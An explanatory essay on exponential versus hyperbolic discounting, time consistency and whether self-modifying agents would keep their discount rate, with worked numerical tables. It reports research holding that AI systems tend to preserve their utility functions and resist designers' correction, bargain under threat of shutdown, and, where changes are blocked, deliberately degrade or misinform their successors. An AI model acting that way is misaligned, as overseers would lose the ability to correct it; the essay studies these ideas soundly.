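# Exponential discounting and self-modification: why a constant discount rate is stable, and when it is not

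## Discounting, self-modification and what it means for a utility function to be stable

Exponential discounting reduces the weight of a future outcome by the same proportion for each further period of delay. Economists use it to model saving and investment, and computer scientists use it to define what an artificial agent should maximise. It is considered stable because someone who follows it and makes a plan today will still favour that plan tomorrow if nothing unexpected happens, whereas most other ways of discounting by delay lead to a change of mind. This matters for an agent that can rewrite itself, because it could also change its discount rate, and it is not obvious whether it would ever want to.

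### Weights on later outcomes

Suppose that time is divided into periods (days, years, or the steps of a program) and that each period has a utility, a number that measures how good it is by the agent's own standard. To compare two plans, the agent multiplies each period's utility by a weight, adds up the results, and prefers the plan with the larger total, called the discounted sum. When outcomes are uncertain, it uses expected utilities instead. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this model in 1937. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give two reasons for using weights. Without them, the utilities over an endless future may add up to infinity, and a reward counts the same whenever it comes.

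In exponential discounting, a single number determines every weight. This number is the discount factor δ, the present value of one unit of utility received one period later. If δ = 0.9, a unit of utility is worth 0.9 now if it arrives next period and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if it arrives in two periods. The discount rate ρ expresses the same thing as an interest rate, with δ = 1/(1+ρ), so a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11 per cent per period. Both apply to utility, not money. A person may care less about a pound next year because she expects to be richer by then, but δ does not include that effect.

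The discount rate can affect which option the agent chooses. For example, the agent might have a choice between 10 units of utility now and 12 units two periods from now. With δ = 0.9, the later payoff is worth 0.81 × 12 = 9.72, so the agent takes the 10. With δ = 0.99, it is worth about 11.76, so the agent waits.

To cover other discounting rules, let s be the decision date, when the agent evaluates a plan, and t the payoff date, when an outcome arrives. D(s,t) is the weight that the agent at s gives to utility at t. Exponential (or geometric) discounting sets D(s,t) = δ^(t−s). Hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists often use to describe human choices, sets D(s,t) = 1/(1+k(t−s)), where k controls how steeply the weights fall. The table uses k = 1.

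| Delay (t − s) | Exponential, δ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + delay) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.048 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.024 |

Each extra period of delay reduces the exponential weight by 10 per cent, however long the delay already is. The hyperbolic weight halves over the first period but falls by only about 5 per cent between the nineteenth and the twentieth, and by period 40 it is larger than the exponential weight. So a hyperbolic discounter is more impatient than an exponential one about the next period but more patient about distant ones.

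Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the ranking of plans, so only the ratios between the weights of different dates affect a choice.

### Schedules that move with the present

The weights in both columns of the table depend only on the delay, so each column is a delay-based schedule, which Lattimore and Hutter call "sliding". The whole schedule moves forward with the present. A payoff due on day 10 is ten days away on day 0 and one day away on day 9, so its hyperbolic weight rises from 0.091 to 0.5. A date-based schedule instead gives each calendar date a fixed weight, whatever the decision date.

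In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) used a glass of champagne on September 26 to explain the difference between weighting a pleasure by how far away it is and weighting it by its date. If he gives the champagne a certain weight because the day is many months away, that weight will probably rise as the day approaches. If he gives it that weight because September 26 is his birthday, the weight will stay the same as the day approaches.

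The same contrast is clearer in two agents with a cut-off. The first cares equally about the next ten years and not at all about anything later. Its schedule is delay-based, so its cut-off moves a year later with each year that passes. The second cares equally about every year up to 2050 and not at all about the years after. Its schedule is date-based, so its cut-off stays fixed and gets closer each year. On January 1, 2040, the two agents have nearly identical weights, so their preferences on that day alone would not be enough to tell them apart.

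### Time consistency, stationarity and time invariance

Writers on discounting often treat three different properties as one. Each concerns whether a ranking of outcomes stays the same after a shift in time, but they differ in what is shifted.

An agent is *time-consistent* if it ranks the remaining plans the same way at every decision date, unless it learns something new. Lattimore and Hutter note that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later prefer $100 immediately to $110 a day later. This is inconsistent because the payments and their dates are the same in both choices. A walker who cancels Sunday's hike after seeing a storm forecast can still be time-consistent, because the forecast is new information.

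Preferences are *stationary* if, at a single decision date, moving two dated outcomes by the same amount of time leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose someone would rather have one scoop of ice cream tonight than two tomorrow. If her preferences are stationary, she also prefers one scoop in thirty days to two in thirty-one. She can state both preferences today, so testing for stationarity doesn't require waiting a month.

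Preferences are *time-invariant* if they stay the same when the decision date and the outcomes are shifted by the same amount of time. Suppose that on Monday an office worker would rather take a short break now than a long one in two hours. Her preferences are time-invariant if she feels the same on every other day about that day's breaks. The preferences of people who grow more patient with age are not time-invariant, since someone might take an immediate bonus at thirty but at sixty turn it down for a larger one the next year.

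A person's preferences can be time-consistent without being stationary. Suppose that on Monday a man prefers a free Friday evening to a free Saturday evening because a friend is visiting on Friday, but prefers a free Sunday to a free Saturday because of a concert on Sunday. Moving the first pair of evenings forward by a day reverses his ranking, so his preferences are not stationary. Yet on Friday he still wants Friday evening free, as he did on Monday, so his preference is time-consistent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz concludes from cases of this kind that time consistency, unlike stationarity, has some intuitive appeal as a requirement. If an agent's preferences are time-invariant, however, they are time-consistent exactly when they are stationary.

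Experimental evidence supports keeping the terms separate. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) asked subjects to choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, in an experiment that could identify each property separately. At least half of the subjects were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the time-inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences. A questionnaire given on a single day therefore cannot show whether a person will keep to a plan.

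Any delay-based schedule is time-invariant by construction. Only the exponential one also has the other two properties, as Strotz showed for the continuous case.

### Strotz's question

Strotz imagined a person who plans his consumption for the years ahead to maximise its utility as he judges it today, but who is free to reconsider later. He concluded that if the weight on a future pleasure depends on its distance from the present, the person will generally not follow the plan, even if all his expectations about his future desires and means come true. Strotz called the exception the harmony case. In that case, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a person who divides his spending between those two years in advance has no reason to divide it differently when 1957 arrives.

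Economists distinguish two kinds of agent with time-inconsistent preferences. A *naive* agent wrongly expects its later selves to follow its plan, while a *sophisticated* agent foresees where they will depart from it. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of a person whose best plan is to play video games today and clean the room tomorrow. The naive person believes they will clean tomorrow, but the next day they make the same plan again. The sophisticated person cleans half the room today, or promises a roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty tomorrow night.

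These remedies leave the discount schedule unchanged, but Strotz also considered how the schedule itself might change. He supposed that most people start life overvaluing the near future, and that parents and social pressure sometimes replace their original schedule with a constant rate through upbringing, so that their tastes really change. He did not ask whether people would choose this change if they could make it themselves.

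### Choosing a successor

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro raised that kind of question about machines, and about goals in general rather than discounting. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these is a tendency to preserve the utility function. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave as the reason that a change of goals changes everything the system does afterwards. An agent that loves books and somehow acquires the goal of burning them will work against its original aim, not just neglect it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues that a robot that values only winning at chess would resist an attempt to make it value checkers too, since it would then play less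 chess. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as when a change of goals influences how other agents behave.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this reasoning. At each step the agent chooses both an action and the utility function it will have from the next step on. The agent that exists after this choice is the *successor*. The agent can also choose to keep its current utility function, so that its successor has the same one. To evaluate a candidate utility function, the agent predicts what a successor with that function would do and scores the resulting outcomes with its *present* utility function.

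Everitt and colleagues use a chess program to illustrate why it matters which utility function an agent uses to score its future. The program finds a command that would set its own utility to the maximum whatever happens on the board, which would leave it with no reason to win. If it scores the future by its current function, it will not issue the command, because it would then be less likely to win. If its designers had built it to score the future by whatever function it will have then, it would issue the command. Goal preservation thus depends on how the agent evaluates its future, and intelligence alone does not guarantee it. This conclusion is narrower than Omohundro's, and Everitt and colleagues reach it for an idealised agent that knows exactly what every modification would do. Their agent can change its utility per period but not its discount factor.

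The same procedure applies to a change of discount factor. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.9 can give its successor a factor of 0.99, and next period the successor will choose between 10 units of utility immediately and 12 units two periods later. A successor with the old factor would take the 10, while one with the new factor would wait for the 12. The present agent, one period earlier, values the first outcome at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the second at 0.729 × 12, or about 8.75, so in this case it prefers to keep its current factor. The patient successor would value its own choice at about 11.76, but the present agent decides using its own factor of 0.9.

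Miller and Yampolskiy combined Strotz's problem with Omohundro's. They point out that an agent's utility function includes how it discounts, so a machine with hyperbolic weights would in some sense see its later selves as other agents with different preferences, and might rewrite itself to make their preferences match its own. They knew of no earlier model of a time-inconsistent agent that can modify its own preferences.

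### Reflective stability

An agent's utility function is *reflectively stable* if the agent, judging by that function, does not prefer a successor with a different one. An agent with a stable function may still accept a change that makes no difference to any outcome it cares about.

An agent can be rational without being stable in this sense. Economists usually call an agent rational if its preferences are complete and free of cycles and it picks the option it most prefers. Miller and Yampolskiy note that a hyperbolic discounter can meet this standard every day while wishing that tomorrow's self had different weights. Strotz, too, saw nothing "patently irrational" in a person with such an inner conflict, as long as he takes it into account.

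A stable utility function can still be a bad one. The book-burner, once it exists, has as much reason to protect its goal as the book-lover had. Everitt and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of goal preservation, because an agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

A stable utility function can still change. Engineers may overwrite it against the agent's preference, or the agent may accept a partial change to avoid something worse, as Omohundro suggests a system facing shutdown might. An unstable function can also persist if builders lock the agent's code, so that it keeps a discount schedule it would prefer to replace.

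There are three competing positions on whether a constant discount rate deserves its reputation for stability. Its defenders argue that an agent with a constant rate ranks every plan as its later selves will, so by its own standards it usually gains nothing by switching to another rate. Others accept this but argue that any date-based discount schedule, however irregular, is just as stable, so the constant rate is not special. A third group denies that a rational agent must agree with its later selves, so they don't consider a schedule defective merely because the agent would one day depart from its plans.

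## The case that an agent with a constant rate has nothing to gain by changing it

The case for keeping a constant rate begins with a short calculation.

### Why later selves agree

Let u(t) be the utility of period t. On date s, the agent values everything from then on at

V(s) = u(s) + δ·u(s+1) + δ²·u(s+2) + …

If it weights the same utilities from date 0, it gets

δ^s·u(s) + δ^(s+1)·u(s+1) + δ^(s+2)·u(s+2) + … = δ^s × V(s).

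A plan's value on date s is its date-0 sum multiplied by δ^(−s). With δ = 0.9 and s = 3, the multiplier is 1/0.729, or about 1.37. The multiplier is the same for every plan, so the ranking of plans doesn't change. Lattimore and Hutter use this argument to prove one half of their main theorem, that an agent never changes its plan if the weights at each later date are a positive multiple of the original ones.

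Suppose that on date 3 an agent with δ = 0.9 will choose between 10 units of utility that day and 12 units on date 6. The table shows the value of each option as date 3 approaches.

| Decision date | 10 units on date 3 | 12 units on date 6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.29 | 6.38 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 8.10 | 7.09 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 7.87 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 10.00 | 8.75 | 1.14 |

Both values rise by a ninth each period, so their ratio stays the same and the agent prefers the 10 units throughout. Miller and Yampolskiy give the general form for two payoffs, X after one period and Y after two. Today the agent prefers X if δX > δ²Y. One period later it prefers X if X > δY, which is the same condition divided by δ.

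V(s) leaves out the utilities of periods before s, but including them would add the same amount to every plan still open and so would not change the ranking. New information does not break the agreement either, as long as a plan specifies what to do after each possible observation. The walker from the last section can decide on Monday what she will do if she sees a storm forecast on Sunday. If her discount factor is constant, she will still agree with that decision when she sees the forecast.

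*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes an agent that buys a gym membership and then prefers to go home instead of exercising. An agent with a constant discount factor would not do this unless it learned something new. When it decides whether to buy the membership, it weighs tomorrow's exercise against going home the same way it will tomorrow, so if it will prefer to go home, it would not buy the membership.

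### Why a different successor brings no gain

Suppose the agent lists every plan open to it, and plan P has the highest discounted sum at the agent's discount factor δ. If the agent keeps δ, its successor will rank the plans the same way and carry out P or another plan of equal value. If it gives its successor a different factor, the successor will carry out the plan that is best at that factor, Q. Q was already on the list, so at δ it is worth either the same as P or less.

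Suppose an agent with δ = 0.9 can have 10 units now or 12 units in three periods, and can rewrite itself just before it chooses. It values the later reward at 0.729 × 12, or about 8.75, so it would take the 10. A successor with δ = 0.99 would value the later reward at about 11.64 and wait. By the present agent's standard, the rewrite would replace an outcome worth 10 with one worth 8.75, a loss of 1.25. If the choice were five periods away, the rewrite would still mean a loss of about 0.74.

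Some changes to the discount factor don't affect a particular choice. Waiting for the 12 units is better only if δ is above about 0.941, so a successor with δ = 0.93 would also take the 10, and the present agent would lose nothing by the change. But if the choice were between 10 units now and 11 next period, that successor would value the later reward at 10.23 and wait. The present agent values it at 9.9, so it would lose 0.1. Any two different factors lead to different choices for some pair of payoffs, so an agent that expects to face many kinds of choice risks a loss from any change.

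A small change in an agent's discount weights causes only a small loss. Lattimore and Hutter proved that when the weights differ slightly from one date to the next, the loss, measured by the first period's weights, is limited by the sum of those differences. They conclude that rounding errors in an exponential schedule do little harm.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that an agent with a constant factor will not modify its utility function or its discounting. His agent chooses an action at each step and also the decision rule it will use from the next step on. The proof is by contradiction:

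1. Suppose that switching to some new rule would be strictly better than keeping the old one.
2. If the agent takes the same action today in both cases, the new rule's advantage must appear after some observation tomorrow.
3. Tomorrow's utility is the same under both rules, and the same factor multiplies everything after it. Both cancel out of the comparison.
4. What remains is that the new rule makes a better choice tomorrow than the old rule does. But the old rule, by definition, always makes the choice with the highest value, so this is impossible.

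Hibbard assumed that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption and let the agent break ties in any way. They modelled one agent that picks its successor's utility function and another that picks its successor's entire policy, which could be the policy of an agent with a different discount factor. They proved that if the initial policy is optimal, every policy the agent later switches to does equally well by the original standard. A switch might, for instance, speed up the agent's computations while leaving its behaviour essentially the same. The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent actually reaches, so a new policy may contain bad instructions for situations that never arise.

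### The objection that the patient successor collects more

In the example, the patient successor ends up with 12 units and the original agent with only 10, but this gives the original agent no reason to become more patient, however intelligent it is. Preferring 12 to 10 regardless of the dates means giving every date the same weight, or δ = 1. The original agent has δ = 0.9, so it does not rank plans by their total units. The successor would approve of the change, but its approval counts for no more than the book-burner's did in the last section.

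The impatient agent may regret its choice on date 3, when it could have had 12 units and has nothing left to collect, depending on how it weights past utility. If it extends its exponential schedule backwards, the 10 units it received three periods ago count as 10/0.729, or about 13.7, which is more than the 12 it gave up, so it still approves of its choice. If it gives past utility no weight, it will wish it had waited. But it still agrees with its earlier self about every plan that remains open, so the regret gives it no reason to change what it does next.

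Patience with money often pays, and an investor who learns how quickly savings grow may start to save more. She may have changed only her beliefs about what saving brings, but this can look like correcting a discount rate that was too high, which may also make the objection seem persuasive. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money at that rate. This is separate from how it discounts utility. An impatient agent can still make a good investment without changing its discount factor. With δ = 0.9, if it can give up 10 units of utility now for 12 next period, it values the later payoff at 10.8 and waits.

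### Every constant rate endorses itself

The argument does not depend on δ being 0.9. The table shows how agents with four different discount factors choose between 10 units now and 12 in three periods. The last column gives what each agent would lose, by its own standard, if it created a successor that made the opposite choice.

| Discount factor | Value of 10 units now | Value of 12 units in three periods | Choice | Loss from the opposite choice |
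|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.50 | take the 10 | 8.50 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8.75 | take the 10 | 1.25 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 11.64 | wait | 1.64 |
| 1 | 10 | 12.00 | wait | 2.00 |

An agent with δ = 0.9 would refuse to switch to 0.99, and one with δ = 0.99 would refuse the reverse. Reflecting on its discount factor therefore makes an agent neither more nor less patient. This holds even for extreme factors. If each period is a day, an agent with δ = 0.5 prefers one unit of utility today to a billion units in thirty days, and by its own standard it should keep that preference. The argument shows that a constant factor is stable, not that any particular factor is good.

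An agent with δ = 1 gives every period equal weight. Its multiplier δ^(−s) is always 1, so its later selves agree with it too, provided that the totals exist. They may not exist over an endless future. A plan that yields one unit every period and a plan that yields two both add up to infinity, so we can't choose between them by comparing totals. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) avoids this problem by giving the agent a fixed lifetime, after which nothing counts. Lattimore and Hutter allow an endless future without discounting only if the expected reward still to come shrinks towards zero, as it does when the rewards are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

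At the other extreme, an agent with δ = 0 cares only about the current period. The rescaling argument does not apply here, because δ^(−s) would require dividing by zero. The agent is indifferent to everything its successor does, so it has no reason either to change its discount factor or to protect it.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the value of a plan is a sum over periods, which is why past utilities can drop out without affecting the ranking. Suppose an agent instead judged a plan by its worst remaining period. If today were very bad, the agent would be indifferent between a mediocre tomorrow and a good one, since today would be the worst period either way. Once today was over, the agent would prefer the good day.

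Utilities can be summed across periods even if the utility in one period depends on what happened earlier. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same food twice in a row. The utility of tonight's pizza depends on last night's dinner, but the diner can still add up the evenings' utilities.

The agent must also judge changes by its present utility function. Miller and Yampolskiy consider this true by definition, because if the agent were content for its future self to use other weights, the utility function would not really be its own. This defines the term "utility function", but designers can still build a machine that judges changes by another rule, as in the second version of the chess program.

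The argument also assumes that the agent cares only about the outcomes of its choices, and that its discount factor affects those outcomes only through those choices. Everitt and colleagues assume that neither the agent's utility nor its observations depend on the modification itself. Hibbard similarly assumes that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program. If someone paid the agent to adopt δ = 0.99, the payment could outweigh the loss of 1.25.

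The agent also needs to predict what its successor would do. *Preference stability*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, notes that less advanced agents may not understand which modifications lead to which outcomes. Such an agent could mistakenly adopt a different discount factor that it would have refused if it had foreseen the result.

Finally, the discount factor must express a preference, not an estimate. Lattimore and Hutter mention that a constant chance of dying in each period can justify exponential discounting. If δ = 0.9 stands for a 10 per cent chance of death per period and the agent learns that the true chance is 1 per cent, it should use a higher factor. This change corrects a belief and leaves the agent's preferences the same.

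### When there is no best plan

The argument compares every successor with one that carries out the best plan, so it also assumes that a best plan exists. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.6 can collect a reward only once, and the reward starts at 1 unit and doubles every period until the agent collects it. Each period of waiting multiplies the reward by 2 and its weight by 0.6, so the present value grows by a factor of 1.2. Collecting immediately is worth 1, collecting after ten periods is worth about 6.2, and collecting after twenty is worth about 38.3. There is no best plan, because collecting one period later is always better and waiting forever yields nothing.

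In 1983, the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of "EverBetter Wine" that keeps improving forever, and asked when one should drink it (quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013).

In the doubling case, the agent's later selves still agree with it about any two collection dates, by the rescaling argument, but its discount factor is no longer stable. If the agent waits whenever collecting next period would be better than collecting now, it will wait forever and receive nothing. By its own standard, it would do better to arrange for its factor to drop to 0.4 after twenty periods. At that factor, waiting another period would multiply the reward's value by only 0.8, so the successor would collect at once, which the present agent values at 38.3. Arranging the drop one period later would be worth about 46, and each further delay would raise the value again, so there is no best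 successor either.

This problem arises only if the reward keeps growing fast enough to outpace the discounting. With δ = 0.5, the doubling would offset the discounting, and every collection date would be equally good. With a lower factor, the agent would collect immediately. The agent can also have a best plan if the reward grows more slowly than doubling. The essay *Rationalists don’t care about the future* argues that exponential discounting eventually outweighs the gains from expanding through space, unless some loophole in physics allows exponential expansion. If a civilisation expands at a steady speed, the volume it can reach grows with the cube of time. If the reward grew this way, an agent with δ = 0.6 would do best to collect it after six periods.

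If utility per period is bounded, discounting makes the distant future negligible. With at most one unit per period and δ = 0.9, everything after the first hundred periods is worth less than 0.0003 in total. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such an agent has a best plan if it also has finitely many possible actions and observations. In one of their examples, the reward is 1/2 if the agent collects it immediately, 2/3 after one period, 3/4 after two, and so on, rising toward 1 but never reaching it. An agent with δ = 0.9 collects it after two periods, when its present value is about 0.61. An agent with δ = 1 has no best plan in this example, because waiting another period always brings a slightly larger reward.

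## The case that discounting by delay is stable only at a constant rate

An agent with a constant discount rate usually has no reason to change it. No other schedule whose weights depend only on delay is as stable. Strotz proved this for continuous time, and the proof for discrete time needs only simple algebra.

### Why successive weights must keep the same ratio

Let f(n) > 0 be the weight that a delay-based schedule gives to utility n periods away. An agent compares a Tuesday payoff with a Wednesday payoff, first on Monday and again on Tuesday.

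1. On Monday, Tuesday is one period away and Wednesday is two. One unit on Wednesday is worth as much to the agent as f(2)/f(1) units on Tuesday.
2. On Tuesday, the delays are zero and one, so one unit on Wednesday is worth as much as f(1)/f(0) units on Tuesday.
3. If these ratios differ, the agent will accept a trade priced between them on one day and refuse it on the other. To agree on every trade, the two selves need f(2)/f(1) = f(1)/f(0).
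4. Comparing the agent's Sunday and Monday selves in the same way gives f(3)/f(2) = f(2)/f(1), and each earlier start adds another equation. Every weight is therefore the same multiple of the one before it. If that multiple is δ, then f(n) = δⁿ × f(0), which is exponential discounting.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, prove step 3 by setting the price halfway between the two ratios. They also allow for weights of zero. If one self gives a date no weight and another gives it some, the first is indifferent to a payoff on that date and the second wants it, so the two can disagree. The result determines the shape of the schedule but not δ, so it doesn't determine how patient an agent should be.

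Suppose that the person in Strotz's consumption example has 66 units for three periods, and that each period's utility is the logarithm of what he consumes. He does best by dividing the units in proportion to the weight he gives each period. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, he plans to consume 36, 18 and 12 units. After the first period he has 30 units, but his weights for the two remaining periods are now 1 and 1/2, so he consumes 20 and leaves only 10. With exponential weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, he would plan at the start to consume twice as much in the second period as in the third, and he would keep to that plan. Strotz called people who fail to foresee such changes of plan "spendthrifts".

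Stability still requires a constant discount rate if the utility of one moment depends on consumption at other moments, however complicated the dependence. Strotz needed to assume only that, as time passes, past consumption becomes fixed and nothing else in the problem changes except the discount weights.

### A choice between Tuesday and Wednesday

Miller and Yampolskiy give an example of an agent with the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + delay). On Monday, the agent knows that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 units that day and 30 units on Wednesday.

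| Decision date | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 | wait for the 30 |
| Tuesday | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 | take the 16 |

On Monday, a unit on Wednesday is worth two-thirds of a unit on Tuesday, but by Tuesday it is worth only half. The Monday and Tuesday selves therefore disagree about whether to wait for the 30 units on Wednesday whenever the Tuesday payoff is between 15 and 20 units. Both would wait if it were 14 and take it if it were 21.

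The range of disagreement depends on how far in advance the agent considers the choice. Ten days before the earlier payoff, the two weights are 1/11 and 1/12, so the agent would wait for the 30 unless the earlier payoff was above 27.5. On the day itself, it would take any earlier payoff above 15.

### What the Monday self would pay

If the agent foresees on Monday that it will take the 16, it expects an outcome worth 8 by its Monday weights. Forcing its Tuesday self to wait would give it an outcome worth 10, so it would give up as much as 2 units of utility on Monday to bind its later self. Alternatively, it could accept a deduction of up to 6 units from Wednesday's payoff, since 24 units on Wednesday are still worth 8 on Monday.

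The agent might not have to give up anything. On Tuesday it prefers the 16 by only one unit, so if it could arrange on Monday a 2-unit penalty for taking the 16, it would wait and never incur the penalty.

The agent could also change its discounting. A successor that used δ = 0.9 on Tuesday would value the later payoff at 27 and wait, so on Monday the agent prefers this successor to one with its own hyperbolic schedule. The agent's utility function is therefore not reflectively stable. A constant rate works for this choice, but in general the agent would do better to attach its Monday weights to calendar dates, as the next section explains.

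Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that if an AI system's creators had blocked changes to its utility function, the system might deliberately reduce its later self's intelligence or corrupt the information that self receives. The later self would know what its predecessor wanted and that the predecessor had been better able to judge, so it might follow the old plan to avoid making a worse decision. This would not work if the later self could face more situations than its predecessor could give instructions for.

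People also give up money to bind themselves. Strotz took his university salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. He thought people don't do this more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and want to keep their options open. The agent in the example has the same reason for caution. If it binds itself on Monday and Wednesday's payoff turns out to be 10 instead of 30, it can no longer take the 16.

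### Plans that the agent never carries out

In the Tuesday example, the agent loses 2 units by Monday's standard. An agent that can put off a decision repeatedly may lose everything. Lattimore and Hutter show this with the slowly improving reward from the last section, which starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3, 3/4 and so on until the agent collects it. Their agent gives full weight to the current and next periods and none to later ones. At first it prefers 2/3 next period to 1/2 now, so it waits. A period later it prefers 3/4 next period to 2/3 now, so it waits again. It always plans to collect the reward in the next period and never does.

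An exponential agent with δ = 0.9 also waits at first, but it collects 3/4 after two periods, as it planned from the start. The agent with the two-period horizon also has a best plan on every date, unlike the agent offered a reward that doubled forever, but it fails because it abandons each plan one period later.

Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, which has the same effect as a cut-off that moves with the present. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious inconsistency seems rare in these programs, presumably because few strategic games have rewards like those in the example.

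Procrastination can occur without a sharp cut-off in discounting. Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015), in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, describe a smoker who discounts future costs by 1/(1 + delay). Suppose that quitting costs 1 unit now and that this cost grows by about 65 per cent a year. Quitting in a year would cost about 1.65, which he values at 0.82 today, and quitting in two years would cost about 2.72, which he values at 0.91. He therefore plans to quit in a year. A year later, the same calculation leads him to put it off for another year. He never quits, and he dies a painful death whose cost equals the cost of quitting at that time. If he has ten years to live, this cost is about 148. Discounted to the start, that is about 13.5, compared with 0.82 for his original plan.

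In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues tested several discount schedules in a simulation. At each of 200 steps, the agent could take a reward of 4 or forgo it, and forgoing it six times in a row earned a reward of 1,000. The agent used these rules to plan, sampling possible sequences of actions. Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the action planned one step earlier, so their count could miss departures from older plans.

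Exponential discounting produced no inconsistent actions. Agents with δ of 0.4 or less took the small reward and collected 792 units in total, while those with δ of 0.6 or more collected 33,000. At δ = 0.5, the agent sometimes switched between the two strategies, probably because its sampling was too imprecise to separate two plans of similar value. A date-based schedule produced no inconsistent actions either.

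With hyperbolic discounting, the agent acted consistently at ten of the eleven values of k that Lamont and colleagues tried. At k = 1.8, it became what they call "eternally procrastinating", and all 200 of its actions were inconsistent. At every step it planned to take the small reward once more and then start working towards the reward of 1,000, so it also collected only 792 units.

There is reason to doubt the value of 1.8 for k, however. In the paper's formula, a higher k makes an agent less patient, but the simulated agent became more patient as k rose. With k = 1.8, 1,000 units are worth 100 if they are five steps away and about 85 if they are six steps away, so the agent shouldn't delay them for a reward of 4. The simulation shows that a planning program can procrastinate in this way, but it is poor evidence about which hyperbolic weights cause it.

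### Planning around later selves

A sophisticated agent may be unable to bind itself or change its weights. Strotz advised such an agent to choose the best plan among those it will actually follow. The agent can find such a plan by treating its self in each period as a separate player in a game and reasoning backwards from the last decision.

Suppose that on Monday the agent in Miller and Yampolskiy's example can take 9 units immediately instead of facing the choice on Tuesday. A naive agent refuses because it expects to wait for the 30, which it values at 10. On Tuesday it takes the 16, which it valued at only 8 on Monday. A sophisticated agent predicts that it will take the 16 on Tuesday, so it accepts the 9.

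If the 16 were not available on Tuesday, the sophisticated agent would refuse the 9 and wait for the 30, so an option it never takes changes its choice. An agent that maximised a single discounted sum, and preferred 30 on Wednesday to 9 on Monday, would do so whether or not it could also have 16 on Tuesday. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar example to prove that reasoning backwards can produce behaviour that no single set of discount weights would produce.

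The aim of this reasoning is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy from which no self would gain by departing alone, whatever has happened so far. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one exists if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations and the distant future counts for little enough. But there may be more than one, even for their agent with the two-period horizon:

- If it expects its next self to collect the reward, it waits, because the reward will be larger next period.
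- If it expects its next self to wait, it collects the reward now, because it gives no weight to anything after the next period.

Selves that collect must therefore alternate with selves that wait. There are two equilibria: the first self collects and receives 1/2, or it waits and the second self collects 2/3. The discount weights alone do not determine which equilibrium the agent will follow, although Lattimore and Hutter point out that the first self moves first and would do better to choose the second equilibrium.

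In Huang and Nguyen-Huu's method, the agent starts with some policy, such as the naive one. At each date it considers whether stopping or continuing would be better if all its later selves followed that policy, and revises the policy accordingly. It repeats this until the policy stops changing, and under certain conditions the result is an equilibrium. Two agents with the same discount weights can reach different equilibria if they start with different policies.

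Lattimore and Hutter consider the lack of a unique equilibrium another reason to use time-consistent weights. With these weights, all the selves have the same preferences, so every equilibrium has the same value as the best plan. A sophisticated agent whose weights are time-inconsistent also has to know the exact weights of all its later selves.

### Weights that are nearly exponential

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that if an AI system's utility function emerged unpredictably from its code, the function would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. The harm depends on how far the weights depart from an exponential schedule. As the last section mentioned, Lattimore and Hutter showed that the loss from small departures is limited.

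Suppose that each period's reward is between 0 and 1, and that an agent prefers plan P on Monday but plan Q on Tuesday. Rescaling Tuesday's weights doesn't change any preference, so we can make them as close as possible to Monday's. The plans' rewards differ by at most 1 in any period, so switching from Tuesday's weights to Monday's changes the difference in value between the plans by at most the total difference between the two sets of weights. Q is at least as good as P by Tuesday's weights, so by Monday's weights it is worse by no more than this total.

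Lattimore and Hutter extend this to a whole series of selves. If we number them from 1, the first self's loss from its successors' changes of plan is at most

ε + Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T−1).

Δ(k) is the sum of the absolute differences between self k's weights and the next self's, over all the dates that remain for the next self. T is the first date from which everything still to come is worth at most ε to the first self under any plan. If the weights are exactly exponential, every Δ is zero once the weights are rescaled, and since ε can be as small as we like, there is no loss. Small rounding errors make each Δ slightly larger than zero, so they can cause only a small loss if the number of relevant periods is not too large.

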